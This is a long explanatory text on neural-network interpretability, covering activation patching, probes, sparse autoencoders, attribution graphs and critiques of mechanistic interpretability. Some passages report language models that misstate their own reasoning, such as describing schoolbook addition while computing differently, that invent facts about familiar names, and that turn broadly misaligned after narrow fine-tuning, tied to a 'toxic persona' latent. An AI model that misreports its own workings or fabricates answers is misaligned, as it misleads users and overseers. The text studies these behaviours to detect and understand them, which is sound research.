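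The failure is specific to maps optimised for the insertion test. The eleven ordinary methods in the comparison kept between 34% and 46% of their score. That is slightly less than the share of its probability that the original prediction typically kept, as one would expect if the masked images relied on much the same channels. RISE, the method most like LIME and SHAP, kept one of the lowest shares. LIME and SHAP were not in the comparison, but like RISE, they don't search for masks that produce a high score. Searching for such masks doesn't always cause rerouting. Extremal Perturbation searches for them but also requires the mask to be smooth, and its results were close to those of RISE.

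Zhang and McMillan address this by limiting the optimisation. The strict version blocks the part of any step that would push an internal value further from its value on the original image. The looser version only stops units that were inactive on the original image from becoming active. Both brought the share of the score left after removing channels down to the ordinary range, and still gave higher insertion scores than any ordinary method. On black images, the strict version produced the requested answer for only about 0.1% of categories.

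A third version only stopped values from being pushed below their original level. On VGG16 its share was 42%, which looks normal, but it produced the requested answer on black images 95.2% of the time. A map can therefore pass the channel test even if the procedure that produced it creates evidence that isn't in the image.

Zhang and McMillan acknowledge weaknesses in the channel test. Setting a channel to zero can put the network in a state that no real image would cause, and when they used the channel's average value instead, the score sometimes rose. They didn't try activation patching. The test also has no threshold above which an explanation counts as wrong, so it can rank methods but can't establish that any of them is accurate. Both the test and the remedy need access to the network's internals, which the buyer of a black-box model doesn't have.

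The results were also less clear for a vision transformer, where the researchers hid image patches instead of switching off channels. The share left was 45% for the optimised maps and 40% for the version with strict limits, but 47% for AttnLRP, an ordinary method designed for transformers. The black-image test still separated the two versions of the optimised maps, at 99.5% and 0.1%.

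## What does looking inside the model add?

An engineer who can see inside the two circuits for the loan forms can tell them apart with a single input. When both answers are yes, both units of the subtraction circuit have the value 1, and both units of the addition circuit have the value 0. No number of queries could reveal this difference, because the circuits give the same output for every input.

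But reading a unit's value doesn't show whether the circuit uses it. Suppose the subtraction circuit had a third unit that computed "$a$ and not $b$" but had no connection to the output. Its value would match the output on three of the four inputs, and an engineer who only watched it might wrongly conclude that the circuit worked by addition. To test whether the circuit uses the unit, the engineer has to change the unit's value and see whether the output changes.

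### Activation patching on the two circuits

Activation patching makes such a change by copying a unit's value from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure for language models, and it works the same way on the subtraction circuit:

1. Choose two similar inputs with different outputs, such as (1, 0), which gives 1, and (1, 1), which gives 0.
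2. Run the circuit on (1, 0) and save the value of each unit. Here "$a$ or $b$" is 1 and "$a$ and $b$" is 0.
3. Run the circuit on (1, 1), where both units are 1, but overwrite one of them with its saved value.
4. Record the output, then repeat for the other unit.

Copying "$a$ or $b$" replaces a 1 with a 1, so the output stays at 0. Copying "$a$ and $b$" replaces a 1 with a 0, and the output becomes 1 − 0 = 1. So the "and" unit carries the difference between the two inputs. In general, the effect of a patch is

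$$f_{h\leftarrow h(x')}(x)-f(x),$$

where $x$ is the input of the current run, $x'$ is the input of the saved run, and $h$ is the unit that the engineer overwrites. For the "and" unit the effect is 1, and for the "or" unit it is 0.

One successful patch isn't enough to identify the circuit, because the addition circuit also has a unit that passes this test. The table shows what happens on (1, 1) when the engineer copies each unit from each of the other inputs:

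| Unit | Value on (1, 1) | Output, copied from (1, 0) | Output, copied from (0, 1) | Output, copied from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction: $a$ or $b$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Subtraction: $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Addition: $a$ and not $b$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition: $b$ and not $a$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All four units are 0 on the input (0, 0), so the last column also shows what happens when the engineer switches a unit off. In the subtraction circuit, the "and" unit changes the output to 1 in every column. This unit cancels a signal that would otherwise reach the output. The addition circuit has no such unit and no signal to cancel. Each of its units works with only one source, and switching either off does nothing.

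This matters to anyone who wants to edit the program. If the bank decided to flag every applicant with at least one yes, it could do so by switching off the "and" unit, but in the addition circuit, fixing a single unit at any value would not work.

Patching is also a perturbation experiment. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of work on language models, calls such interventions the gold standard for finding which parts of a model are responsible for a behaviour, and contrasts them with correlational analyses. Editing an application is an intervention too, but patching lets the engineer change the steps between the input and the output.

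The direction of the copying also matters. The loan model's 20-point bonus requires both a high income and a low debt. If the program has one unit for each condition, copying the income unit's value from the successful applicant's run into the reference applicant's run doesn't produce the bonus, because the reference applicant's debt is still too high. Copying the value in the other direction removes the bonus. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the first kind of patch tests whether a part is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and the second tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If either condition alone earned the bonus, the first patch would produce it and the second wouldn't remove it.

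### Patching a language model

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token in a text, and every layer updates that list. A researcher can save the list at one layer and copy it into a run on another text.

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool that lets people without technical training copy activations from one run of a model into another. In their example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". They ran the model on a similar sentence about the Eiffel Tower, saved the activation at the word "Tower" in layer 20, and copied it into the same layer of the Colosseum run. The model then answered "Paris".

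The second text determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates where the model represents the language, while copying from a sentence about the Louvre locates where it represents the landmark. If both texts are in English, a patch can't show how the model recognises English, because that process is the same in both runs.

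Someone with no access to the internals could learn that the answer depends on the landmark by replacing "Colosseum" with "Eiffel Tower" and seeing "Rome" change to "Paris". The patch also shows that by layer 20 the activation at "Tower" holds enough information to determine the city. It doesn't show what form the information takes, because a single activation in a large model consists of thousands of numbers. There are also many places to try, since a model with 80 layers and a text of ten tokens gives 800 possible patches for one pair of texts.

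### Finding parts worth testing

Researchers therefore look for smaller parts with a recognisable role before they test anything. One tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as the language of a text, from the model's activations. A linear probe computes $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are fitted numbers, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. If the probe predicts well, the activation contains information about the property. But Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that a probe can't distinguish information the model uses from information it merely carries, such as the information in the loan circuit's unconnected unit.

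A probe also requires the researcher to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large stock of components, using only a few at a time:

$$h\approx\sum_i a_i d_i .$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and nearly all of the amounts $a_i$ are zero for any given text. Researchers read the texts on which a component is active and give it a label, such as "Texas". Many call these components features, but others call them latents, which avoids confusion with a model's input features.

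*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to study why some language models behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. It identified ten latents that strongly affected this behaviour. Increasing them made OpenAI's GPT-4o behave badly, and decreasing them made the badly behaved versions behave better. One latent, labelled "toxic persona", perfectly separated the well-behaved models in the study from the badly behaved ones. Looking inside the models also showed that those trained on different kinds of bad examples had an internal change in common. Questioning the models could have identified the badly behaved ones, but not this shared change.

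Attribution graphs go further by tracing how latents affect one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a language model's neurons with latents trained to imitate them. In an 18-layer test model, their largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. For each text they study, they therefore add a correction for the replacement's errors, so that its output on that text matches the original's exactly. They also hold the attention pattern fixed, which determines how information moves between tokens.

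An arrow from latent $s$ to latent $t$ then has the strength

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

the activity of $s$ multiplied by the weight that connects it to $t$. For example, if $s$ has an activity of 2 and the weight is 1.5, $s$ contributes 3 to the input of $t$. All the arrows into $t$ add up to its total input. Even a short text can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the latents and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

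Pruned graphs can still be large. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) builds similar graphs by splitting up a model's weights instead of its activations. Its pruned graph for predicting "his" in "The prince lost his crown" has 160 components.

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, not the original, so Ameisen and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses. They test these hypotheses by increasing or decreasing latents in the original model and comparing the results with the graph. Anthropic has also released a version of the tools for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), so they can be used on models other than its own.

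### A diagnosis the model didn't mention

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model reads about a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. It has to name one other symptom to ask about, and answers "visual disturbances".

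Visual disturbances are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The word "preeclampsia" appears in neither the question nor this answer, but latents that respond to it were active. According to the graph, the latents for pregnancy and high blood pressure contributed most to the preeclampsia latents, which in turn activated latents for other symptoms of the condition. Latents for diseases of the bile system, a second possible diagnosis, were also active.

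To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia latents in the original model by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value. They had grouped the latents before seeing any results. The latents for other preeclampsia symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely answer changed to "decreased appetite", a common symptom of bile disorders.

Someone who could only edit the question might delete the pregnancy or lower the blood pressure, and both edits would presumably change the answer. But these edits could have the same effects whether the model inferred the diagnosis before answering "visual disturbances" or had learned directly that doctors ask pregnant women with high blood pressure about their eyesight. Suppressing the diagnosis inside the model, while leaving the question unchanged, distinguishes these two explanations, and the result supports the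 first.

It would be simpler to ask the model for its reasons. In this case it went on to write that the symptoms suggested preeclampsia. However, Lindsey and colleagues show with an addition problem that such statements can be wrong. When they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The attribution graph showed two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5.

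Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95, so the rough size stayed right and only the last digit changed. Queries alone would have given the correct sum whichever method the model used. The match with the graph is not perfect, though. The 8 could come from adding the remaining 9 to itself, but suppressing the 9 instead gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to itself.

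In the medical result, the model's top answer changed in one textbook case, which doesn't show how often the model reasons through a diagnosis. In another case, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was weighing two diagnoses or just naming a symptom common to both. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, and say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

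### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

The same paper tested whether the model plans ahead when it writes poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed latents for "rabbit" already active at the line break, before the second line began, which suggests that the model didn't choose the word only on reaching the end of the line.

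Lindsey and colleagues then activated latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended the next line with the chosen word. It often changed the rest of the line to fit, as when a poem about moonlight ended with a meadow's "verdant green". In the carrot poem, the change had an effect only when made at the line break, which is evidence that the model selects the final word there.

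Editing the first line wouldn't have shown whether the model plans its rhymes, because a model that plans and a model that improvises would both switch to a different rhyme if "grab it" became "see it". The evidence for planning is also incomplete, since the researchers found latents for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not plan, or the latents may not capture the plan.

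### Replacing a spider with an ant

These cases involve few examples, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the ones that worked. A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested a similar idea on 50 questions.

In an example from the 2025 paper, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first infer that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the latents for Texas and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link wouldn't depend on the Texas latents, so replacing them wouldn't produce the capital of California. The graph suggested that the model also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

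The later study used a different tool, the Jacobian lens. For each word, it finds the direction in the model's activations that, on average across 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. The researchers can then swap the strengths of two words' directions. If an activation has strength 5 in the "spider" direction and 1 in the "ant" direction, they change these to 1 and 5 and leave the rest of the activation alone.

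One question was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" doesn't appear in it, but the lens detected "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across the 50 questions, these swaps produced the answer matching the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers chose each replacement at random from the same category, so they couldn't pick only the pairs that worked best.

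The "spider" direction might partly encode "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves at different depths of the network. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

Replacing "spins webs" with "lives in an anthill" would presumably also change 8 to 6. This would show that the answer depends on the description of the animal, but a model that had memorised the number of legs for each description would also change its answer. The success rates of 54% and 70% are strong evidence that the models often use the unspoken step. Failed exchanges are harder to interpret, because the model may have taken a shortcut or the lens may have found the wrong direction.

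The study also shows that finding information inside a model isn't enough to establish how the model uses it. The researchers gave the model passages in one language, such as Spanish, and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens detected "Spanish" during both tasks, but this representation affected only the answer about the author. The model must have used some other representation of the language to continue the text. A probe that found "Spanish" in the activations would not have revealed this difference.

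### Predicting failures on new inputs

Knowing how a model computes its answers may also suggest where it will fail. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) give an example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on computer code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit therefore had few connections, which made the computation easier to follow.

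One task was to finish a list in the programming language Python. A simple list needs one closing bracket, while a list inside another list needs two. Gao and colleagues traced how a model decides:

1. Some units detect opening brackets.
2. A later unit averages this signal over all the tokens so far.
3. The model writes two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold, and one if it isn't.

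Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model gets both right. But after 20 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 2/20 = 0.1, so the model wrongly writes one bracket.

Gao and colleagues predicted this weakness from the circuit and confirmed that the complete model fails on longer lists. Ordinary models of similar ability, with mostly nonzero weights, failed in the same way.

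An analyst could have found the failure with queries alone by trying longer lists. But LIME explains a text by hiding some of its words, so it would never have produced a list longer than the original. It would probably have reported that the opening brackets mattered, which is true but gives no reason to suspect a problem with length. The internal analysis showed which queries were worth making, and a query then confirmed its prediction.

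The example comes from unusually favourable conditions. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks because they seemed simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each circuit. They also say that sparse models are very inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many single weights could be explained in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones.

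Lindsey and colleagues used an internal mechanism to explain why an ordinary model makes up answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to refuse questions about people by default, unless latents for familiar names suppress the refusal. The researchers asked which sport an unknown person, Michael Batkin, plays, and the model replied that it couldn't find a record of him. When they activated the latents for familiar names, it named a sport, apparently at random.

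This suggests that the model will make things up when it recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he hadn't written, and some of the same latents were active. Suppressing these latents strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Testing many names without looking inside the model might have shown that false answers are more common for well-known people, but not that recognising the name switches off the refusal. The account is still incomplete, because the researchers had to change the latents by large amounts, and activating the latents for unknown names didn't stop the model from answering a question about Michael Jordan.

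Huang and colleagues more systematically compared internal and external information for predicting whether a language model's answer would be right, especially after a change to the question that shouldn't matter. In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had found that the model represents two intermediate results, whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one.

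For each new question, Huang and colleagues copied these internal results into runs on other questions that the model had answered correctly. If the model had computed the results properly, the answers to those other questions should change predictably. The more often they did, the higher the estimated probability that the original answer was right. They compared this estimate with the model's stated probability for its answer, which is sometimes available without looking inside the model, and with ordinary probes.

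They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the price task, before and after they changed the currency symbol:

| Method | Usual questions | Different currency symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Copying the intermediate results | 0.907 | 0.856 |

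The probe did best on familiar questions but no better than the model's own probability on the new ones. It had apparently learned to rely on information that happened to correlate with correct answers but had little to do with how the model reached them. Copying the intermediate results worked much better on new questions. Across five tasks with two kinds of change each, it was the best method in eight of the ten settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

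The advantage depends on how well researchers already understand the task. On a broad multiple-choice exam, where they knew little about the mechanism, copying did no better than the model's own probability on the usual questions. On a test of following instructions with longer prompts, the probability did better, scoring 0.931 against 0.860 for copying. Huang and colleagues also didn't compare copying with rephrasing each question several times and checking whether the answer stays the same, an obvious alternative that doesn't require looking inside the model.

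## Do internal methods avoid the same problems?

Activation patching is also a perturbation method, applied to values inside the model. It can therefore create combinations of internal values that no real input would produce, much as permutation importance can create data records that describe pregnant men.

For example, the subtraction circuit for the bank's two forms computes "$a$ or $b$" and subtracts "$a$ and $b$". Suppose an engineer runs it on (1, 1) but replaces the "or" unit's value with its value from the run on (0, 0). The "or" unit is now 0 while the "and" unit is still 1. No input gives this combination, because the "or" unit is 1 whenever the "and" unit is. The circuit then outputs −1, which it never does in normal use.

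Suppose the bank's software flags an application whenever the output is not 0. This works correctly on real applications, because their output is always 0 or 1. In the patched run, turning off the "or" unit changes the output from 0 to −1, which raises a flag. The engineer might wrongly conclude that the "or" unit normally prevents flags, when real applications are flagged only if that unit is 1.

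The patch did give accurate information about the wiring, because the "or" unit adds 1 to the output whatever the "and" unit does. The −1 is real behaviour, but it never occurs in use, like a random forest's prediction for an impossible record.

### Internal states that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such states are hard to avoid. For example, a layer might have two units whose values, on real inputs, always lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). If one input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), copying the first unit's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle.

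They prove that, with enough pairs of inputs, copying a single unit's value from one input to the other will eventually produce a combination outside the natural region, unless that region is a rectangle (or the equivalent in more dimensions) with sides parallel to the axes. In such a rectangle, one unit's value doesn't limit the other's, so every combination is possible. When one feature's value limits another's, marginal replacement creates impossible records for the same reason.

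Grant and colleagues then tested three techniques on language models. The first shifts activations by the average difference between two groups of inputs. The second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for directions in the activations that play the role of a chosen variable and patches only those. All three moved the activations measurably away from their natural distribution. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the findings wrong, but they are concerned about larger changes, such as those made by Lindsey and colleagues, who multiplied some values by up to 15.

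An unnatural state is harmless if its unnatural features do not affect the rest of the network. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a value, changing it from 3 to 5 does not change the output, even if 5 never occurs alongside the other values.

Grant and colleagues constructed a small network to show how the harmful kind arises. Three ReLU units feed its output, and a total above zero means "class A". A researcher adds the average difference between A and B states to each B state, to test whether the network uses that difference to distinguish the classes:

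| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Real A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Real B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B case after the shift | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B case after the shift | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The shift turns both B cases into A, but through different units. The first case becomes A only through unit 3, which is inactive on every real input, while the second uses unit 1, as some real A cases do. A researcher who recorded only the outputs would miss this difference and could consider the experiment a complete success.

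A hidden route can also go unnoticed because it has no visible effect at first. In an extended version of the network with a third class, C, the shifted B case is still classified as A. If another part of the network adds a signal of 0.8, the answer changes to C, though the same signal would not change the answer for any real A or B case. Detecting this would require testing the patch in the right context, and there are too many contexts to test them all.

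Researchers disagree about how much these dormant pathways matter. Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that methods like DAS can activate them and so misrepresent a network's mechanism. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that an explanation is still useful if it allows researchers to predict and control the network. Both can be right, since an intervention can reliably control a network through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. But reliable control is then not enough to show how the network computes its answer on ordinary inputs.

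### Keeping patches natural

Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS's search for directions to keep patched states closer to natural ones. The penalty pulls each patched state towards the average of real states with the intended variable values. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In a simulation, it reduced the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions found with it worked better on classes left out of the search.

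They acknowledge that staying closer to natural states lowers the risk of hidden routes but doesn't eliminate it. They suggest projecting the shifted states onto the region between real A states, and report that the B cases in their small network then no longer become A. But a state can lie between real ones and still be unlike any of them. The projected states lie exactly halfway between the two real A states, where the total is 0, so the network doesn't classify that point as A either.

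Allowing only natural states also has a drawback, which it shares with conditional replacement. If two units always have the same value on real inputs, changing only one of them always creates an unnatural state. A researcher who allows only natural states can therefore never find out which of the two the output depends on. This is the same problem as in Janzing's example of two identical inputs, but with units inside the network.

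*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, tries to detect unnatural states instead of preventing them. It records a component's activations on normal runs, computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and measures how far a patched activation $a$ is from them:

$$D=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)} .$$

By default, it flags activations with $D$ above 2. It labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output, and "harmless" otherwise.

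Both thresholds are questionable. For activations that follow a Gaussian distribution, the average of $D^2$ equals the number of values in the activation. An ordinary activation with 100 values therefore has a $D$ of about 10, and a threshold of 2 would flag practically every normal run unless the library rescales the distance. The size of the effect is also a poor guide to harm. A large effect may be genuine, and a patch with little effect in one context may still activate a hidden pathway that changes the answer in another. According to the library's description, Grant and colleagues showed that a non-trivial share of large patching effects are spurious, but they demonstrated spurious effects only in networks they had constructed and didn't estimate how common such effects are.

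### Eighty-five circuits in one network

A researcher who avoids unnatural states may still find several explanations that fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to output 1 if exactly one input is 1, the same task as the bank's two forms. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time.

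They then interpreted each circuit by assigning every unit a logical operation consistent with the unit's values. Each circuit had about 536 such assignments on average, for a total of 45,543.

One unit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, so its values are 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It computes "or" if a researcher counts every value above 0.5 as "true", but "and" if the cut-off is 1.5. The values don't determine which cut-off is right, and the number of possible interpretations multiplies with several such units.

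Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of units that might carry out the steps. This test was causal, since changing the units had to affect the output exactly as changing the corresponding step would affect the algorithm's output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so interventions on the network's internals didn't show which algorithm it used.

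The problem grew with the size of the network. Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on up to four logical tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that large language models may differ, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in those models should explain why.

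Méloux and colleagues had all the wiring of a single network and could calculate every value in it, so only the shorter description of the network was ambiguous. An outside analyst who can't tell the subtraction circuit from the addition circuit faces a different ambiguity, because those are two programs with different wiring.

Part of the ambiguity comes from a lenient test, because running a circuit alone shows that it can do the task but not that the complete network relies on it. If two groups of units can each produce the answer, both pass. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring a causal justification for leaving out the other units. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation.

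Redundancy can also hide a unit's importance. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described a "hydra effect", in which switching off a component that seemed important may leave a model's behaviour unchanged because other components can do the same job. Suppose a program approves an applicant if at least one of two units is 1, and both are 1. Switching off either one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Shapley values handle this case better because they average over the orders in which the units can be revealed. The first unit revealed adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each gets 1/2. The same calculation would work for input features or internal units, but it is impractical for a large model's units because there are far too many of them.

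### Findings in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found that activity in parts of its brain significantly predicted emotional situations. The analysis had tested many parts of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that research on neural networks has similar problems. They gave the language model BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe trained on the activations also predicted this to some extent.

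The probe can succeed reliably because a random network still turns different words into different numbers. "Wonderful" and "terrible" remain distinguishable, and the probe itself can learn which is positive. The activations therefore contain the information the probe needs, even though the model has not learned to recognise sentiment.

Méloux and colleagues collect similar findings for other methods. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders can recover components that look interpretable from untrained language models. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) showed that maps of the pixels an image classifier is most sensitive to can still look plausible after someone randomises the classifier's weights. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that existing methods for matching an algorithm to a network's internal states can, in general, succeed on a random network. According to Grant and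 colleagues, this result assumes that the mapping between the algorithm and the internal states is flexible enough. Such a mapping can itself perform the computation that the researcher hopes to find in the network.

LIME and SHAP can correctly give non-zero scores on an untrained network, because it still has an input-output function to describe, even if that function is useless. The scores become suspicious if they stay the same after training has changed the function.

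The simplest control that Méloux and colleagues propose is to repeat the analysis on the same network with random weights. Suppose a probe reaches 80% accuracy on the trained network, and the best result from 99 random versions is 72%. If training had made no difference, the trained network would have had a 1% chance of scoring highest of the 100. When Méloux and colleagues used such a test on probes, it eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They consider it a very low bar, because passing it shows only that training changed something.

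They would also like researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and to report its uncertainty. A researcher would first specify which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The best explanation $e$ is then the one that minimises the average error

$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D\bigl(q(C),S_e(q)\bigr)\bigr],$$

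where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, $q(C)$ is the network's true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference. The task is identifiable if only one explanation achieves the minimum, apart from differences the researcher has decided to ignore.

LIME already has this form. Its questions are the model's outputs on weighted perturbed samples, its explanations are linear models, and its error is the squared difference between the two models' outputs. With enough samples, LIME normally has a single best explanation, unlike the search for circuits. That explanation can still be bad. For example, LIME with five bins gave a coefficient of zero to features the model used.

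### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

In March 2025, after disappointing results, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, until then their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. By December 2025, the company's mechanistic interpretability team had gone further. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

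The harmful-intent result is evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors, but weaker evidence against using them to discover something unexpected. A researcher who has examples of harmful and harmless messages can train a classifier on that distinction, whereas an autoencoder learns its components without being trained for the task. The "toxic persona" component in GPT-4o was useful because nobody had to know in advance that it existed.

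A sparse autoencoder is a stand-in for the model, like LIME's linear fit or Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model, and it may leave out something the model uses.

### The general case against mechanistic interpretability

An AI Frontiers article cited DeepMind's decision as evidence in a broader case. It argues that large neural networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following individual molecules. The networks' weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to follow must leave out almost everything, including the unusual cases in which dangerous failures tend to occur.

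The article also concludes that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent". It cites DeepMind researchers who spent months finding the units that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. Their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. It also cites a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence but responded to quite different kinds in another dataset.

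The argument about compression is a strong objection to any claim to explain a whole model, but most useful explanations concern one behaviour. For example, Gao and colleagues' short account of how a small model closes brackets was enough to predict where the model would fail. Compression is a more serious problem for attributions, which reduce a model's response to one number per feature.

Some of the article's evidence against mechanistic interpretability comes from pixel maps that stay much the same when a model's weights are randomised. But these maps attribute the output to parts of the input and don't describe internal steps. The article recommends representation engineering instead, which finds and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. This too requires access to the model's internals, so the difference between the two approaches is the level of detail they study.

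DeepMind's team later changed direction, in effect conceding part of the criticism, though it didn't present the change as a reply. The strongest disagreement came in late 2026 from researchers who think networks are much easier to interpret than the field had assumed.

### Can researchers read single neurons?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron in one image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. On this view, researchers need a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

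Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this was mostly a mistake. He helped find the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination. In an audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that he calls preliminary, with positive and negative activations counted separately, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI estimated that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

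Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations a researcher includes. The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a given passage or a random one.

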